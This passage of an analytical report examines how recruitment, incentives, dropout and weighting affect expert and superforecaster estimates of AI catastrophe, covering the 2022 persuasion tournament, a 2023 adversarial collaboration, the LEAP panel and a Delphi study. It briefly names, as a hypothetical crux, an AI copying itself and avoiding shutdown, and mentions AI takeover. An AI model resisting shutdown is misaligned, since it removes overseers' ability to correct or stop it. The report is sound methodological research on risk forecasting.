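| McClain and colleagues | US-based authors and speakers at 21 conferences | 7,933 | 1,013 (13%) | "Major harm to humans" within 20 years: 20% said extremely or very likely |
| Field | NeurIPS authors, students, contacts and safety fellows | 1,090 | 111 (10%) | Catastrophic risks are overstated: 43% agreed |

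In the table, surveys with broader lists seem to find less concern about extinction, but this difference in priorities could come from the people, the questions, or both. The two teams with the broadest lists wanted to compare researchers with the general public, so they asked questions that suit the public, about things like fake news, personal data and jobs. Those questions were the least likely to reveal concern about extinction. The teams that recruited only machine-learning authors were mainly interested in forecasting, and asked for probabilities.

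Respondents recruited from different lists gave fairly similar answers where the survey questions overlap. False or inaccurate information ranked first among the concerns Pew listed for its experts and among the harms the UCL team listed for preprint authors, and it was also a leading concern for the conference authors in the AI Impacts surveys. The scales and wording differ, so the percentages are not comparable. Views on extinction can't be compared in this way, because neither Pew nor the UCL team asked for its probability in their broader surveys.

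A survey team could separate the two effects by asking people on both kinds of list both kinds of question. The UCL team never invited 65,710 authors on its list. If it invited them and got usable replies at the same rate as before, it would have about 2,800 answers to the AI Impacts question on extinction or disempowerment. AI Impacts could ask a random part of its sample to name the one thing that worries them most.

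If its records still link answers to names, the UCL team could also compare respondents who had published at the six venues that AI Impacts uses with those who had not, to see how often each group named existential risk. This would not require sending another e-mail. About 126 respondents named existential risk in total. If the two groups were of similar size, a difference of two percentage points would be large enough to detect.

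## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 people made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They typically spent dozens of hours each, whereas respondents to a survey e-mailed to thousands of authors spend a few minutes. The AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. The organisers chose the experts from people who had applied, so the tournament has no response rate. How well its estimates represent expert opinion depends on who applied, whom the organisers accepted and who stayed to the end.

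### Four stages and several kinds of reward

Three months before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments are badly suited to this subject. Feedback on accuracy comes slowly, and short-run events that reliably point to long-run outcomes are hard to find. Their tournament therefore combined forecasting with debate, in four stages:

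1. Each participant made forecasts alone.
2. Participants joined a team of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts. They discussed the questions and could change their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts. The merged team debated the questions, and its members forecast again.
4. Participants saw the forecasts and discussions of the other teams, and could revise their own one last time.

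*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an economic analysis that relies on the tournament's pandemic forecasts, describes two of the rewards. Participants could win prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and on some questions they could earn money by correctly predicting other participants' forecasts. A third reward went to people whose written reasons persuaded others.

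Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, which might tempt people used to tournaments to give low probabilities. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* raises this worry, along with the possibility that experts were protecting their reputations. It points out that most of the money rewarded other things, such as persuasive arguments and correct forecasts of intermediate events. These rewards gave participants a reason to take the exercise seriously, but didn't penalise careless answers about 2100.

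### How the organisers found the experts

Recruitment began with a short online form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, where anyone could leave an e-mail address. The organisers promised a longer survey once "broader recruiting efforts" began. According to the tournament's full report, they then contacted organisations working on existential risk, relevant academic departments, and research laboratories at major universities and companies. They also advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people expressed interest.

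One call for participants, posted on an online forum for the EA community, invited people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and encouraged those unsure whether they qualified to apply anyway. It included recommendations from William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of EA, and Luke Muehlhauser, who expected to fund later research of this kind. Their recommendations would attract people who already followed the debate about existential risk but would mean little to most machine-learning researchers.

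The same call asked for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks, and offered between $2,000 and $10,000 depending on engagement and accuracy. For someone who worked the minimum hours, $2,000 comes to between $42 and $56 an hour, compared with $200 an hour for AI Impacts' survey, which paid $50 for 15 minutes. The tournament's pay was probably a weak incentive for a well-paid researcher at an AI company, so interest in the subject must have been a large part of the reason to apply.

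Analysts rated the applicants on their publications and work history, and the organisers offered places to those with the most expertise. This kept out enthusiasts without relevant qualifications but could not bring in qualified people who never applied. According to the first appendix of the full report, those who signed up cannot be called representative of the experts in each field.

Unlike most researchers who recruit by open call, the organisers should have the opinions of many applicants they rejected, because the application form included questions about existential risk. If the accepted applicants were much more worried than the rejected ones, the screening raised the estimates. Comparing the two groups would take little work, but it wouldn't show what people who never applied believe.

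Superforecasters qualified for the tournament differently. They had earned their title by forecasting questions that usually resolved within two years, which required no interest in catastrophe. However, they also had to decide whether to spend months on existential risk. Those who find the subject absurd may have declined, in which case even 0.38% would be too high an estimate for superforecasters in general.

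### Who the 169 participants were

| Group | Participants |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 89 |
| AI experts | 32 |
| General experts on long-run risks to humanity | 15 |
| Biorisk experts | 12 |
| Nuclear experts | 12 |
| Climate experts | 9 |

The five expert groups add up to 80 people. (A Forecasting Research Institute summary of the AI results swaps the totals, listing 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.) The experts included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and generalists at think tanks.

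About 42% of the experts (roughly 34 people) had attended an EA meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters (roughly eight). In a survey of participants, 44% of the experts said they had spent more than 200 hours, or about five working weeks, in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. Many of the other experts were presumably specialists in AI, nuclear policy or biology whose ordinary work is not about extinction.

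These percentages describe all 80 experts. The 34 who had attended a meetup could include all 32 AI experts or none of them, so the share of AI experts with EA ties may not be 42%. Attendance is also a weak sign of what someone believes, and people disagree about whether such ties distort the estimates.

Immediately after giving the 42% figure, the full report says it presents the forecasts of domain experts, meaning experts answering about their own subject, separately from those of other experts. This divides the results by subject but not by EA attendance. Dividing them by attendance would put a limit on how much the attendees could have affected the results. Suppose that 13 of the 32 AI experts had been to a meetup and gave the 13 highest estimates. Without them, the median would be the tenth-lowest of the 32 answers. If that answer were 2%, the attendees' forecasts could explain little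 of the gap with the superforecasters, and if it were 0.3%, they could explain all of it.

### Forecasts by experts and superforecasters

The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Their medians for AI were:

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 37 |
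| Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |

The AI experts' 3% is lower than the 5% median that conference authors gave AI Impacts in the same summer for the general version of its question. The figures aren't directly comparable, because AI Impacts also counted permanent disempowerment and set no deadline. But the tournament's AI experts did not give an unusually high estimate, even though the organisers had recruited them partly through groups concerned with existential risk.

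Experts also gave higher estimates than superforecasters on other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median domain expert put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6% and of catastrophe at 20%, compared with 1% and 9% for the median superforecaster. In percentage points, the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. But the ratio between their extinction estimates was nearly the same for both risks. Domain experts put extinction from nuclear war at 0.55% and superforecasters at 0.074%, a ratio of 7.4, compared with 7.9 for AI.

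The gap was smaller for less extreme events. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* reports that domain experts' final median forecast was a 10.25% chance that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100, while superforecasters' was 4%. For other pathogens, the medians were 8.14% and 3.62%. Only 14 biosecurity experts answered, so the ratios between the two groups' medians are rough.

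Experts may give higher estimates in every field because they know things about their own subject that generalists miss. They may also have entered the field, or the tournament, because they already saw the world as dangerous. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks. This correlation fits the second explanation slightly better, since knowing about neural networks doesn't give someone a reason to expect nuclear war. But it could also arise because some people give higher probabilities to any unlikely event.

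The answer format can also change estimates of unlikely events. When the organisers surveyed members of the public, those who answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", gave extinction estimates about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, because the experts already had opinions and the superforecasters were practised with probabilities. If the format affected one group more than the other, it would account for part of the gap between 3% and 0.38%.

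Another pool of skilled forecasters might also have given a different answer. Users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1.9%, five times the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. One reader of the results pointed to three apparently strong forecasters (Metaculus, the group Samotsvety, and Peter Wildeford) whose estimates of AI risk were all higher than the average superforecaster's. The reader acknowledged that three cases are little evidence and that community ties may have influenced the comparison. The 0.38% is therefore best described as the view of these 89 superforecasters, and it is only weak evidence of what good forecasters in general believe.

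### What 32 answers can show

With 32 answers, a 95% confidence interval for the median runs from the 11th-lowest answer to the 22nd-lowest, or roughly the middle third of the group. For 89 superforecasters, it covers about the middle fifth. The interval's width in percentage points depends on how much the people near the middle disagree.

Chance can't explain the overall gap between experts and superforecasters. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement compared the confidence intervals for total extinction risk by 2100. The upper end was twice the lower end for superforecasters and three times the lower end for domain experts. Since the superforecasters' interval contains their estimate of 1%, it cannot extend above 2%, and the experts' interval, which contains their estimate of 6%, cannot start below 2%, so the two intervals can at most touch.

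The tournament can show that this group of experts disagreed with superforecasters, but differences among the experts are harder to establish. Besides the 32 AI experts, there were 15 general researchers on long-run risk and 33 specialists in biology, nuclear weapons or climate. For the general researchers, the upper end of the interval for total extinction was five times the lower end, so a twofold difference between their median and the AI experts' could easily be due to chance. The tournament therefore can't show with much confidence whether people who build AI are more or less worried than people who study catastrophes.

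Some questions drew even fewer AI experts. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, which covers matters such as spending on AI training, pools forecasts from every kind of expert because the sample of AI experts was small. About two-thirds of those pooled were AI experts or general risk researchers, and most of the others specialised in another subject. An "expert" forecast on AI spending from the tournament may therefore include the views of climate or nuclear specialists.

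These intervals measure only chance variation, so they give no sign of whether the recruitment channels favoured worried people.

### Months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money by persuading others. The final estimates therefore depend heavily on the opinions that participants brought with them. If experts and superforecasters had persuaded each other, recruiting too many worried people might have affected those estimates less.

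Ideally rational forecasters who share their evidence and respect each other's judgement should move closer together. Karger and colleagues suggest that the participants behaved more like ordinary people, who look for evidence that supports what they already believe. People are more tempted to do this when forecasting the distant future, because a wrong answer won't embarrass them soon. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk.

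The pattern of extreme long-run forecasts may have another explanation. Even an unbiased forecaster would predict an ordinary 2024 and a terrible 2090 if they thought AI would become dangerous only when it far exceeded human abilities. The evidence also concerns only one side of the debate. Superforecasters who dismissed AI risk were equally safe from embarrassing feedback, so the same habit could have made their estimates too low.

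The organisers hoped that skill at predicting other participants' forecasts would be an early sign of good judgement about the distant future. People with this skill gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. But the mix of participants could have produced this result. Most people assume that others think as they do, so anyone whose opinions are close to the middle of a group can predict the group well without special insight. Superforecasters made up 53% of this group and tended to give low estimates. In a tournament with more experts and fewer superforecasters, the more worried participants might have predicted the others' forecasts better.

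Several participants blamed the format. The two sides had been forecasting for months before they met, and online discussion in the merged teams was optional. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for comments, by which time their memory of the details had faded. Another wanted to discuss disagreements on calls, because written comments posted days apart seemed too slow for such complex questions. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

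These complaints help explain the failure to converge. The tournament was also a weaker test of persuasion than "four months of argument" suggests, because experts and superforecasters debated each other for only part of that time, and many were tired. A shorter exchange between small groups who spoke to each other might have changed more minds.

### Why half of the experts leaving matters

About 19% of the superforecasters dropped out, compared with 51% of the experts. Roughly 72 superforecasters and 39 experts finished, so the superforecasters' share of the group rose from 53% to 65%. An average across all participants would therefore have moved towards the superforecasters' view even if nobody changed their mind. Reporting the two groups separately avoids this problem, but the experts who stayed may still have differed from those who left.

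One reader of the results suggested that the experts who joined and stayed may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. Superforecasters already spend long hours on forecasts, but this is an unusual way for a working academic to spend a summer. If the reader is right, the experts' median is too high to represent their fields. The reader proposed giving all participants a personality test and recruiting a third group of university researchers who work on unrelated topics. If those researchers also gave high estimates, willingness to join might explain more of the gap between experts and superforecasters than expertise does.

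No data support this theory yet, and the opposite is possible. Experts who were deeply worried about AI may have left because they had urgent work to do, or because they thought they had nothing to learn from generalists.

The organisers could test both ideas by comparing the first-stage forecasts of experts who left with those of experts who stayed. With about 40 people in each group, the comparison could detect a large difference but would probably miss a small one.

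### Forecasts that have already resolved

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On three standard tests of language models and one mathematics contest, they had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

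| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. All four outcomes reflect the same surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, so together they provide little more evidence than one would. The results seem to favour the experts on the speed of AI progress by a factor of perhaps three or four, rather than the factor of about 65 that multiplying the ratios would give if the outcomes were independent.

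The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

In both fields, the experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI, which advanced quickly, and less accurate about climate technology, which did not. People who choose to work on a technology may tend to be optimistic about it. If so, the experts did better on AI partly because optimism happened to be right in that field, and only partly because they knew more.

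Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could explain. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, so the participants had some skill. However, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still no evidence that the median beat the trend rule.

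*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, written before these results, treats the tournament as the "gold standard" for estimating the risk of biological catastrophe. It argues that the participants combined good track records, expertise and incentives, and that critics should have to justify starting from other figures. Using the tournament's figures as a default is reasonable when the alternative is one person's guess. But that doesn't help a reader choose between the two groups when one estimate is eight times the other, nor have the accuracy results.

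The most direct test is to compare participants' accuracy with their views about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk, so neither the worried nor the unworried can claim that the better forecasters agreed with them. With at most 169 people, the analysis could easily have missed a true correlation of around 0.1, but it would probably have detected a strong one.

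Near-term questions also provide little evidence about which of the two views is right, because people who hold them often make the same predictions. The participants most and least concerned about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators.

The superforecasters' clear mistake about AI progress has limited consequences for their estimate of extinction by 2100. Suppose a superforecaster had thought there was a 50% chance that anyone would build AI powerful enough to threaten humanity by then, and recent progress made this seem certain. If nothing else changed, the estimate of extinction would double from 0.38% to 0.76%, still only about a quarter of the experts' 3%. Most of the remaining disagreement would be about what powerful AI would do and whether people could control it, which a mathematics score does not measure. Faster progress might also leave less time to make AI safe,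 which would justify a larger increase, but how much larger would again be a matter of judgement.

The next large group of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, it would be another sign that the superforecasters underestimate AI progress, but if he doesn't, the result would barely distinguish the groups, since both thought that outcome far more likely.

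## Later forecasting panels: choosing by opinion and choosing by prominence

The experts in the 2022 tournament applied to take part. The Forecasting Research Institute has since chosen people in two other ways. In 2023 it recruited 22 people for their opinions about AI risk and had them argue for two months, to find out why informed people disagree. In 2025 it began surveying several hundred people policymakers would be likely to consult about AI, to find out what prominent experts expect.

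### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried specialists

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the 2023 study, an adversarial collaboration in which people on opposite sides of the dispute worked together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The eleven sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) all came from the 2022 tournament, where they had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. They had also impressed the organisers or other participants with their reasoning and willingness to collaborate.

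For the concerned side, the team wanted people who would probably put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10% and could explain why. It first asked staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, to suggest names. It then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalists who knew the subject, at organisations such as Rethink Priorities and Epoch.

Both sides estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term covered extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year.

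| Group | Starting median | Final median | Starting mean | Final mean | Final range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the sceptics had little to do with this. Three said they were encouraged by how governments and the public were responding to AI after the release of GPT-4. Another had reconsidered how often other species died out after humans arose, one now thought an AI takeover was more likely to stop short of catastrophe, and one gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

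Both sides expected powerful AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But concerned participants expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and sceptics by 2450. Sceptics also expected society to respond to the danger, and thought it would be hard for even an advanced AI to kill everyone. That difficulty explains only part of the gap, because sceptics gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity by 2100, and concerned participants gave 32%.

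The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. Sceptics gave a 30% chance, and concerned participants 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human well-being very low in that time. Several sceptics said that even a 1% risk of catastrophe was alarmingly high, so "sceptic" here refers to their low estimates for this century and doesn't imply indifference to the subject.

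Participants also looked for "cruxes", meaning events by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group finding that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning whether this had happened would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, on average. Much of the remaining disagreement was about what counts as good evidence. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants gave such arguments more weight, and pointed out that the arrival of humans had been disastrous for many less intelligent species.

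### What a sample chosen by opinion can show

The study can't show how common either view is, because the team decided in advance how many people would hold it. The team also aimed to recruit people whose forecasts were below 1% or above 10%, so a researcher who gave the usual AI Impacts answer of 5% would have fit neither group. The average forecast depended on the mix of participants, so it isn't an estimate of what experts believe. The starting mean for all 22 participants was about 14.5%, but it would have been about 8% with 16 sceptics and six concerned participants who gave the same average answers as their groups.

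This kind of sample is much better for studying the reasons behind people's views. A random sample of 22 researchers might include only two or three people at either extreme, and few of them would spend dozens of hours arguing. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read material recommended by Open Philanthropy staff and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere, and both sides could summarise the other's arguments well. This weakens the theory that superforecasters gave low estimates in 2022 because they had never properly heard the case for concern.

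However, the sceptics were a hard group to persuade. They had already spent months in the tournament and still put the risk of extinction below 1%, and anyone whose estimate the tournament had raised above that level was ineligible. Their lack of movement may therefore be weak evidence of how people new to the subject would respond. The team also discusses the lack of movement in a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

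The selection also makes it hard to separate opinion from profession, because nearly all the sceptics were superforecasters and all the concerned participants were domain experts. Expecting slow change may be a habit of successful short-run forecasters rather than a cause of scepticism about AI. To test this, the institute would need to add worried superforecasters and more AI researchers who are unworried. If the worried superforecasters also distrusted long theoretical arguments, that distrust could not explain the disagreement between the two sides.

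### Whom the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel invited

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe a very different approach. The team chose experts for their prominence, using separate lists for four professions, and extended the lists from 1,773 names to 4,013 when too few people joined. The panel, known as LEAP, answers a new survey roughly every month, and the institute plans to continue it for at least three years.

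| Group | Main lists | People on the extended lists | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | Most-cited AI authors; highly cited younger authors; lead authors of top-rated NeurIPS and ICLR papers; professors at leading departments | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economists | Most-cited authors on AI, technology and growth; a panel of leading US economists; speakers and attendees at events on the economics of AI | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
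| Industry | Contributors to leading AI models; technical staff at AI companies that had raised at least $500 million | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | Research staff from 62 think tanks, or AI programmes within them | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

The overall share is 7%, lower than in any of the AI Impacts rounds. But LEAP asked for a multi-year commitment, and the people it sought to recruit receive many such requests.

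The four groups in the table add up to 280 people, but 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys. Most of the other 59 were probably among the 172 people Murphy and colleagues invited at the suggestion of existing invitees. If all 59 were, about a third of those referred took part, several times the share for the main lists. To avoid gathering only like-minded people, the team asked each person to name two experts they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. Other researchers could easily do the same, although people may still know only the more moderate members of the other side.

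Prominence is also an imperfect guide to who understands advanced AI. The search for highly cited authors covered topics such as mineral prospecting and earthquake early warning, as well as neural networks and language models. The panel does include some of the frontier-company staff whom conference lists miss. Of its 76 industry members, 20 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, which is too few to describe opinion at any one company.

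The institute recruited other participants more easily. It invited 67 superforecasters through Good Judgment, the company that maintains the list of them, and 60 took part. Most of the 1,400 members of the public came from an online platform, where they had worked hard on the institute's earlier studies. The institute weighted this group to match the US population, but people who enjoy long forecasting tasks may still differ from everyone else.

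### Pay and dropout

Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, or about $167 per survey. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, which works out to roughly $227 an hour. That is slightly more than AI Impacts paid and at least four times the minimum rate in the 2022 tournament. Superforecasters receive half as much per survey and typically spend 90 minutes on it, or about $56 an hour. Both groups can also win prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued explanations.

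Murphy and colleagues report that the number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, then by 4% between the second and third. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports 277 experts in the second wave. Only 339 completed any of the three surveys, so the first fall would be at most 18%. Industry staff were the least likely to join and the most likely to miss a survey. Of the 76 industry members, 57 answered the second survey, compared with 60 of the 68 economists.

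Retention since then has been fairly good. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first wave and the eighth, about nine months later. At least 60% of the original experts returned, even if all 60 superforecasters were among the 264. By comparison, about half of the experts in the 2022 tournament left within a few months.

### Weighting by effective altruist ties

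Because the invitees are prominent, the team could look up details about those who never joined, including whether they had ties to EA. Other surveys of AI researchers have not used such ties for weighting. Murphy and colleagues defined them broadly so that their count would be an upper limit. They included people who had endorsed EA or described themselves as close to it, people who had received funding connected with it or whose employers had, and anyone whose work focused on AI safety or catastrophic risk.

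About 14% of invitees had EA ties by this definition, compared with 28% of the experts who took part, so people with ties were about 2.4 times as likely to participate as people without them. Some of the difference may come from the referrals and later lists, because the 14% figure covers only the original list. Staff of the leading AI companies made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of participants, so they were about 40% as likely to take part as everyone else.

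Defenders of AI Impacts could only guess at this ratio when they suggested 1.5, while the 2.4 was measured, though for a different survey. EA ties are only a rough sign of concern, and EA members may join a forecasting panel lasting several years for other reasons, such as an interest in forecasting. Still, the figure shows that willingness to take part can vary by outlook more than the defenders assumed.

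The team corrected for this by giving less weight to participants with EA ties and more to company staff. It also adjusted for age, experience, gender, education and continent, and weighted each of the four professions as a quarter of the result, although policy specialists were 35% of participants. After weighting, people with EA ties counted for 12% of the first survey and staff of leading AI companies for 16%.

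Weighting made no meaningful difference to the forecasts in the first three waves, and the four professions gave similar answers. Those waves covered the speed of AI progress, its use in science and its adoption, but not catastrophe, where the finding may not hold. Ties to EA probably predict someone's fear of extinction better than their forecast of electricity use.

These ties could have only a limited effect on the panel's median. Even if every expert with EA ties gave an estimate above the median, reducing their share from 28% to 14% would lower the median only to the estimate now at the 42nd percentile. Where estimates vary widely, the new median could be noticeably lower, but it could not fall from high to negligible unless estimates dropped sharply between the 50th and 42nd percentiles.

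### Experts' estimates of catastrophe in 2026

LEAP asked about AI catastrophe in its ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026. As in 2022, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. This time, participants gave separate estimates for a world in which AI progresses slowly until 2030 and remains a capable assistant, and one in which it progresses rapidly and matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The 2026 figures below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), and the 2022 figures from a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute.

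| Catastrophe caused by AI by | Superforecasters, 2022 | AI experts, 2022 | LEAP experts, 2026, slow progress | LEAP experts, 2026, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 2% | 10% |

An expert's overall estimate should lie between their figures for slow and rapid progress. If so, the median overall estimate for 2100 is between 2% and 10%, below the 12% from the AI experts of 2022. The figure could be lower because the open call in 2022 attracted unusually worried experts, or because LEAP also includes economists and policy specialists, who may worry less than AI researchers do. The 2022 experts had also spent months on the subject before giving their final answers, whereas LEAP experts usually spend less than an hour on a survey with several other questions.

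### Whether superforecasters and experts have moved closer

Despite the sixfold gap on catastrophe in 2022, superforecasters now expect as much from AI as the experts do, or more, on most of the questions for which the institute's 2026 summaries compare the groups:

| Question in spring 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median year in which most LEAP experts will agree that AGI exists, if they do so before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | not given |
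| Median year in which AI will complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Chance that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in one event by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Share expecting AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most LEAP experts will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. AGI here means AI that outperforms a highly skilled professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Because the panel's members will decide whether this has happened, recruitment and dropout could affect how the question is resolved as well as the forecasts.

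Between the first and eighth waves, nine months apart, the superforecasters' average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-point scale of technological importance. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, so the gap between the groups halved. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated these averages from people who answered in both waves, so a change in membership can't explain the shift.

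The same comparison isn't possible with 2022, because the institute recruited different experts and asked different questions. The tournament's expert estimates for AI came only from AI specialists, while LEAP gives half of its weight to economists and policy specialists. The tournament also asked for unconditional probabilities, and it took place before ChatGPT appeared, when 2030 was eight years away instead of four. Superforecasters have had good reason to revise their views since then. In the 2022 forecasts that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, the median superforecaster expected AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad ten years later than it did, and the median expert expected it five years later than it did.

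The gap on catastrophe may also be as wide as before. The institute's summary of the ninth wave gives catastrophe estimates only for experts, and compares the groups on an event that kills 50 people. A superforecaster could easily expect such an event and still think it extremely unlikely that 10% of humanity will die. In the adversarial collaboration, the two sides' estimates differed by only two percentage points on the arrival of powerful AI but by more than a hundredfold on catastrophe. Agreement about timelines in LEAP is therefore poor evidence of agreement about extinction.

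Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) also disputes one of the institute's summaries. In February 2026 the institute reported that superforecasters were the most optimistic group about AI becoming better than top human forecasters, with a median date of 2028. Good Judgment objects that this summary is very different from what the full report shows. The company has a commercial interest in human forecasters, but its objection is a reason to check the full results before quoting a headline about any group.

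The institute could test how much recruitment matters by asking LEAP's members the 2022 catastrophe question in its original form and asking the tournament's participants again. If the two sets of AI experts now gave similar answers, the lower figures in LEAP would reflect changed opinions, the other professions or the new question format. If the tournament's experts were still much more worried, recruitment would be the more likely explanation.

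Recruitment methods can already be compared on one question. Among LEAP experts, 57.5% expect AI to benefit the United States, very close to the 56% that the Pew Research Center found among conference authors and speakers in 2024. Choosing people for their prominence seems to have made little difference here, unless a change in opinion between the two surveys offset the effect.

### Prominent experts and the speed of progress

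Prominent experts can still be poor forecasters. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress. In the eighth wave of its survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI system would complete software tasks lasting 3.4 hours with 80% success, which also seems too low. METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed in May. The median superforecaster predicted 3.5 hours, so this weakness was not limited to the experts.

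A different mix of professions would probably not have corrected the error, since computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts of progress. But the error could affect how readers should interpret the panel's estimates of catastrophe. The median expert put the risk by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If experts underestimate the chance of rapid progress, they will give too much weight to the 2%, and their overall estimate will be too low by their own reasoning.

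## Expert panels that rank AI risks

Forecasting panels such as LEAP mainly ask how likely something is. A government or company with a limited budget also wants to know which risks to tackle first. Three recent studies asked experts to rate risks, safeguards or areas of research.

Recruitment can bias probability estimates without changing how the risks are ranked. If an open call attracts people who add five percentage points to their estimate for every risk, all the estimates will be too high but the order will still be right. The order can change when recruitment favours people who are especially worried about some of the risks. A small difference in worry is enough to change the order of risks with similar estimates.

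### Four routes into the Delphi study

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland ran the largest of the three studies. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report the judgements of 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 kinds of risk, ranging from toxic content to AI-assisted weapons. The Delphi study had rounds in September, October and November 2025, and participants could add written comments to their ratings. Most of the experts (214, or 79%) completed all three rounds.

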